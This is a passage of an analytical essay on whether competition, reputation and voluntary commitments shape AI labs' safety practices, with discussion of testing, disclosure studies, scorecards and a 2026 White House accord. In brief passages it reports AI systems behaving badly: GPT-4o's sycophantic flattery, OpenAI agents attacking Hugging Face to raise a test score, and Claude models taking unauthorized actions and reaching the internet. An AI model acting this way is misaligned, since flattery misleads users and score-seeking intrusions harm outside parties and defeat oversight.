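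OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy and to let such problems block a release. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. But many users missed GPT-4o, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Companies still have a commercial incentive to make AI flattering. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with an AI. Those who got a flattering AI became less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Part of the harm falls on the other person in the conflict, who isn't a customer.

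None of this proves that rivalry caused the GPT-4o mistake, because even a monopolist might train its model on users' ratings. But competition makes good ratings more valuable, since users who dislike one chatbot can switch to another.

AI systems can also pursue a high score when no customer is involved. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to do better on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, an outside group that examined the attack, attributed it to score-seeking rather than a long-term scheme. Some of the misconduct people attribute to markets may therefore come from training AI to maximize any imperfect measure.

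### How labs behave under pressure

Labs seldom publish how long they tested a model, which tests they dropped or when they had originally planned to release it, so much of what the public knows comes from employees and testers who spoke to journalists. In 2024, OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that the company had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

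Both explanations could be true. Automated tests can do in a day what once took weeks, and a small update needs less testing than a new model. But labs also have less time for testing. With about two months between releases, a lab that tested each model for six months would always be selling a model about three versions old.

Executives say that competition influences them. In February 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan explained why the company had dropped a promise to stop training under certain conditions. He said that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. His explanation is direct evidence that rivals' speed affected a safety policy, but it is also a convenient excuse.

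Rivalry can also push labs toward safety, in what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few people do this. Competition for staff could well have this effect, since researchers can judge a lab's practices better than most customers. But Amodei gives no figures, and his account supports his company's strategy.

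AI labs have an obvious financial motive to move fast. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years, and says that labs will have to outpace their competitors to earn it back. This explains why a lab might rush, but it isn't evidence that any lab has done so.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

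Some labs have slowed down despite the competition. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks, the first time it had done so for safety reasons, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). It was responding to the attack on Hugging Face and to its finding that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own policy called for a pause.

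Anthropic soon disclosed a pause too. It had stopped using its higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Nolan observes that the two companies now seemed to compete over which took safety more seriously, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

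These pauses show that competition doesn't rule out restraint, but both followed serious incidents. It is less clear whether competition contributed to those incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in three of them, a misconfigured test environment let its models reach the internet. Either haste or ordinary carelessness could explain such a mistake.

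Amodei announced Anthropic's next delay on November 30 and said it didn't follow an incident. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

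Anthropic delayed one training run by six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, and adds that the true figure is probably slightly higher. Anthropic didn't stop its research, so it can spend the six weeks improving the methods it will use in January.

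The same group estimates that Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new models would have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic could lose customers by releasing a model six weeks late, even if the delay barely affects when AI becomes dangerous. The delay is therefore decent evidence that a leading lab will accept some commercial risk for safety, but weak evidence that it will give up much progress. Moving 100 specialists to other work may be a larger sacrifice than the delay.

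Anthropic was also unusually free of financial pressure at the time. It had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on November 19, less than two weeks before it announced the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic would have turned to other stages of training at that point in its cycle anyway. Another replied that if the company used the delay as cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. Outsiders can't tell whether the delay changed Anthropic's plans without seeing the original schedule.

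### Better evidence from other fields

Researchers have measured the effect of competition more directly in fields that keep better records. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who work out protein structures. The field has objective measures of quality, and the first team to publish gets most of the credit. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and scientists finished those projects faster but did them less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that the race to publish was partly responsible.

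Competition can also make firms careless about harm to outsiders. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, but the extra pollution mostly affected other people. An AI lab is in a similar position when its customers want a model that rarely refuses a request.

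Competition can also make organisations more careful, and English hospitals are an example. After a 2006 reform gave patients more choice of hospital, death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition, according to Martin Gaynor and colleagues in *Death by Market Power* (2013). The government fixed prices, so hospitals had to compete on quality, and the patients choosing a hospital were the ones who would suffer if its care was poor.

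These studies suggest that the effect of competition depends on what firms compete for and who is harmed. Competition improved care when patients could reward it, but it lowered quality when being first brought most of the credit and encouraged leniency when the harm fell on outsiders. AI labs face all three kinds of pressure, so we can't tell from average results in other industries which is strongest.

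### The comparison that would settle the question

A few changes would make the experiments much more informative. Researchers could randomly assign some people to race a rival and others to work alone, with the same rewards for speed. They could also make a setback cost a bystander money instead of the player. El and Zou's experiment needs a version in which the audience rates each message on its own, with no rival. If the models became just as dishonest, the cause would be the pursuit of approval rather than competition.

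For firms, the best test would compare the same lab's releases with and without sudden pressure from a rival. A rival's surprise launch is useful because the lab doesn't choose when it happens. Researchers would need to know which tests the lab had planned, which it finished and which known problems it left unfixed. Counting completed tests is better than counting days of testing, since automation can shorten testing without making it less thorough.

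Suppose a lab normally finishes 95% of its planned tests. A rival then unexpectedly launches a better chatbot. The lab finishes only 70% of the tests on its own new chatbot, but 90% of those on a weather model that has no close competitor. The weather model's 5-point drop probably has a cause other than rivalry, such as a staff shortage. Subtracting it from the chatbot's 25-point drop leaves 20 points that rivalry could explain.

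One such case would prove little, and researchers would probably need several years of data. Five labs that each released a model every two months would produce 30 releases a year, and only some of those would follow a surprise launch. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could start collecting this data if their agreements let them see release plans and publish the totals.

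## Do reputation and voluntary promises change what firms do?

A lab under pressure to hurry might still slow down if it would lose customers, investors or its reputation by being careless. The government would then have less need for penalties. But this works only if enough people are willing to give something up for safer AI and can tell which companies provide it.

### What customers will pay for

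The most direct test would offer people two chatbots, one of them demonstrably safer, and measure how much more they paid for it. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The closest recent evidence concerns privacy. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each person made six choices between two imaginary subscriptions, and could also choose neither. The subscriptions differed in price and in how the company handled conversations. Zou converted the choices into dollars using the ratio

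$$\text{willingness to pay} = \frac{\text{effect of a feature on people's choices}}{\text{effect of a one-dollar price cut on people's choices}}$$

On average, people would pay $11.20 a month to keep humans from reviewing their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training data. These amounts may be too high, because nobody had to pay and the calculation leaves out cases where someone chose neither subscription. About two-thirds of the ChatGPT users surveyed had no paid plan.

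People can behave differently when they spend real money. In *Unwillingness to Pay for Privacy* (2012), Alastair Beresford and colleagues let people buy a DVD from either of two online shops, one of which asked for more sensitive personal data. When that shop was €1 cheaper, almost every buyer chose it. When the prices were the same, buyers chose the two shops equally often.

Privacy benefits the person who pays for it, but when a lab releases a model early, as in the earlier example, most of the harm falls on people who aren't customers. Jens Hainmueller and colleagues found in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015) that some shoppers will pay to help strangers. They put labels on coffee in 26 American grocery stores, and sales of the two most popular coffees were almost 10% higher with a Fair Trade label than with a meaningless one. Sales of the more expensive coffee held steady when its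 price rose by 8%, but a 9% increase cut sales of the cheaper one by 30%. AI buyers don't have a recognizable label like this.

*PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on personalized chatbots, used a bidding method that could measure demand for safety:

1. Each participant stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four models.
2. The researchers picked one of the models at random.
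3. Anyone who had bid at least what the model cost to provide could subscribe at that cost. Nobody else could.

People do best by bidding what a subscription is worth to them, because their bid can't change the price. Suppose the subscription costs £3. Someone who values it at £5 gains £2 by bidding £5, but gets nothing by bidding £2. Someone who values it at £2 but bids £4 pays £3 and loses £1. If researchers gave a random half of the participants an independent safety rating before they bid, the difference between the two groups' bids would measure what the rating was worth to them.

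Trust doesn't always bring customers. Of the 592 people in Zou's survey who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of all users and Claude for 7%. Among people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Zou concludes that companies earn trust when people use their products, although people may also choose a product because they already trust it.

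Customers could leave an untrustworthy company fairly easily. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% used different assistants for different tasks. Customers who stay with such a company probably lack the information or the motive to switch, at least if they haven't built up a long history with one chatbot.

### Investors who say that safety pays

Investors often say that they value responsible companies. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, cite a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, of whom 73% (about 41 people) agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to be more successful financially. But only 27% (about 15) felt that their firm had expertise on the subject, and only 14% (about 8) rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

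The survey is weak evidence about investors in general. Reframe Venture, one of its organizers, recruited participants through an open call in its newsletter and hoped for 100. Investors who already cared about responsible AI were more likely to see the call and answer it. Even a random sample of 56 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The organizers also promote responsible investing, and Project Liberty Institute's *Pioneering VC Survey* reports in its headline that nine in ten investors see a financial opportunity in it. But in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, the organizers acknowledged that investors were struggling to use this conviction in their decisions.

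Even in a larger survey, investors could agree with a statement without having to act on it. An investor who believed that safety is profitable would accept a higher price, or slower growth, for a share in a careful company. Records of what funds paid for otherwise similar companies would show whether investors do this. The belief is also ambiguous, because safety and success could go together only because successful companies can afford better safety practices.

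Investors' behavior in the fall of 2026 is not very encouraging. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Less than two months later, investors put $81 billion into its shares. They might have paid even more without the warning, but it didn't keep them away. One would expect this of shareholders who can lose only their investment while everyone else bears the rest of the harm.

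OpenAI hinted that public shareholders might make caution harder when Sam Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. On the day of those reports, the New York Times wrote that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. It would be useful to know whether the story made investors demand a lower price.

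Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare AI to the used-car market that the economist George Akerlof described in a 1970 paper, because a careless lab can make the same claims as a careful one. They cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Distrust of the whole industry gives no lab a reason to behave better than its rivals.

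### What large companies disclose

Disclosure could help buyers and investors tell companies apart. American law requires listed companies to describe their most significant risks each year in a filing called a 10-K. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 of these filings for words such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024.

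Companies are supposed to use that section for significant risks, so mentioning AI there suggests that they take it seriously. But the researchers found an average of only 2.7 sentences on AI risk per company in 2024. They also read 444 statements from 50 companies and found that many were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing. The most common subjects were legal and competitive risks to the company itself.

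Reputation probably explains little of the increase in AI risk disclosures. A company that leaves out a significant risk can face lawsuits and government penalties, and a vague sentence about AI is an easy way to guard against both. Companies also underreported climate risks until regulators intervened.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of documents. They collected 539 annual reports, policies and other public documents for the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. An AI model marked passages in which a company acknowledged any of 24 risks, and people checked the results. The researchers also invited companies to correct errors or send missing documents, but only 16 replied.

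Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000, with a margin of error of 8 points. This is consistent with the study of American filings. A company that warned only that new AI laws might raise its costs would count in that study but probably not in this one, which looked for harms such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy.

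Saeri and colleagues compared the companies' documents with the judgments of 272 experts and found that almost no company acknowledged several of the dangers the experts considered most severe, including racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both written a great deal about misalignment but weren't publicly traded when the researchers drew it.

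Companies may manage risks they never mention, so the study can't show how careful they are. It does suggest that they mostly discuss dangers regulators and journalists already ask about. There is also little sign that silence hurts them. The theory of unraveling assumes that buyers read silence as bad news, but most large companies are silent here, so buyers would have to think badly of most of them at once.

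### Public scorecards

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, tries to make the leading AI developers easier to compare. It gives a developer one point for each of 100 kinds of information the developer makes public, such as where its training data came from. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025.

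The rise in scores shows that public scoring can lead companies to disclose more. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the average company disclosed new information on about 17 of the 100 points. The fall is harder to interpret because the 2025 edition used new criteria and added several companies. But Meta, which appeared in both editions, lost about half of its points.

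In 2025, IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and the large frontier labs were mostly in the middle. The researchers suspect that these labs want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one, which would mean that reputation sets only a low minimum standard.

The *AI Safety Index* bears more directly on how labs behave. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, gathers the evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies. A small panel of outside experts then grades each company in six areas.

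| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D |
| Alibaba | Not graded | Not graded | D− |

Most grades improved over the year, but the criteria and the panel also changed. A company can raise its grade by answering the survey more fully, which is useful to outsiders but doesn't make its models safer. In both 2025 editions, no company received more than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from AI it can't control, which is the area customers are least able to judge for themselves.

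### The promises of 2023

Companies can also make promises and let the public hold them to account. In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what the models could do. Nine more companies joined later.

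Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on their commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), using only public evidence. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

These scores could be too low for a company that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret. They could also overstate the effect of the promises, because companies may have promised what they already intended to do. Nobody can say how much the commitments changed companies' behavior without knowing what they would have done otherwise.

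A promise is easier to check when it includes a number. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling AI smarter than humans. Fortune reported in May 2024, just after OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this work, that the team had never received anything close to that amount, according to people familiar with its work. OpenAI's business continued to grow rapidly.

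Labs have sometimes kept expensive promises, as when OpenAI paused for two weeks in 2026 to comply with a rule in its own safety policy. But that same year, Anthropic openly dropped its promise to stop training under certain conditions, citing its competitors. A company can usually rewrite a promise it wrote itself, and it has the strongest reason to do so when the promise would stop it from doing something it wants to do.

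### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The next set of promises came after several labs disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the companies develop frontier models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta), and the sixth is the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

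1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. They should also keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Opinions differed on how much the accord had settled. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump but didn't sign it, said companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

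The accord didn't say who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or limit the assessment to minor risks. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the objection is sound. Credit ratings have the same problem, but these auditors have no license to lose.

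The original accord had no deadlines either. In early December the six companies agreed to some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum standards for the controls and aim to have the board committee meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Anthropic and OpenAI already have embedded evaluators, so the promise to hire an auditor may change little for them.

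The government has limited means of enforcing any of this. The officials in charge belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It has told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The threat may have some effect, since the government buys AI, controls exports and could support a tougher law. But the labs also know that the president has repeatedly opposed strict regulation.

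### How much safety the accord could buy

Gan uses the model of racing labs to estimate what the accord could achieve if it worked well. In the main case, each lab puts 50% of its computing power into making models more capable, 5% into safety research and the rest into serving customers. The table shows the results if audits led every lab to raise its safety share, both with racing and with a common rule on speed.

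| Share for safety | Share for capability research when labs race | Risk of catastrophe when labs race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

In Gan's model, five times as much computing power for safety lowers the risk by less than a third. One reason is that Gan assumes diminishing returns, so the larger share makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. Another is that labs respond by going faster, because a month of delay prevents less harm when research is safer.

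In Gan's model, the extra safety work would have cut the risk to about 46% if labs had kept their capability research at 50%. Speeding up raises the risk to 53.6%, which cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. Most of the remaining risk comes from how fast labs were already going. If audits make safety research more productive instead of increasing the amount of it, speeding up cancels 26–34% of the gain.

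The speed-up in the last row is probably too large. It leaves no computing power for customers, which doesn't hurt labs in the model because their payoff depends only on what they are worth at the end, but real labs need money from customers along the way. The accord also doesn't oblige labs to spend more on safety, so 25% is a generous guess at its effect. The calculation assumes both the 75% risk and the value of safety research, which nobody has measured. It supports the narrower conclusion that audits can reduce the danger a good deal without changing labs' reason to race.

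### Audits and norms before law

Supporters of voluntary measures reply that such measures don't have to solve the whole problem. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that laws arrive too slowly to influence a market that changes this fast. Independent certification could give buyers a usable signal in the meantime, and a later law could build on it. Much of the evidence already exists in the labs' test results and incident records, so the main task is to standardize and verify it.

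Saeri and colleagues recount that companies' voluntary reports of their emissions were inconsistent at first. An international task force recommended a common format in 2017, and regulators later made similar reporting compulsory. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to report emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% compared with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. Because the law required this reporting, the reduction is better evidence that voluntary standards are useful as a step toward law than that they can replace it.

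The accord could develop in the same direction. According to its text, it may make sense to turn the four layers into law. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the head of the task force may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Even before then, a public promise can have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a court might use the accord's four layers to help decide what a reasonable developer would do.

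Voluntary programs can also work poorly for years. After a leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the Canadian chemical industry created the Responsible Care program, and the American industry adopted it in 1988. The American members promised to follow codes on safety and the environment, but no outsider checked whether they did, and the program didn't punish violations. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members reduced their pollution more slowly than companies that hadn't joined. Membership may have let companies look responsible without making the effort to follow the codes.

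The AI accord is better designed in one respect, because it calls for outside auditors. But an audit only helps if it affects someone's decision. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that certification will achieve little if buyers care more about price, speed or brand, and they want purchasing rules, insurers and investors to take certification into account. The accord lacks a penalty, but large buyers such as government departments and banks could supply one, without any new law, by refusing to buy from labs with bad audits.

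### What would show that reputation binds

Customers may have to punish a broken promise heavily to deter it. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year from its customers and could gain $500 million by breaking a promise. If everyone found out, losing 5% of those earnings for a year would cancel the gain. If outsiders discover only one broken promise in four, the lab would have to lose 20% each time it was caught. Data on cancellations after a well-documented scandal would show whether customers ever punish a company that heavily. Researchers should compare the company with its rivals over the same weeks to avoid mistaking a general decline for a punishment.

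Another test could compare the safety plans that labs publish with those they don't. If reputation matters, labs should abandon published plans less often than unpublished ones that have become equally expensive to carry out. But labs probably publish the plans they most expect to keep, so the comparison would overstate reputation's effect. It would be fairer to compare unpublished plans with promises that someone else helped choose, like those in the accord.

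The accord's first deadlines will reveal little about whether it changes what firms do, because a company can meet them by hiring people, writing documents and holding a meeting. A better test will come when an auditor finds a serious fault in a model that is ready to sell. If the lab delays the model without a government order and before any embarrassing incident, the cause could be reputation, fear of lawsuits or sincere concern. Researchers could separate reputation from the other causes by checking whether labs delay more often when the auditor is free to publish. The accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so a serious fault could stay secret and leave the lab's reputation unharmed.
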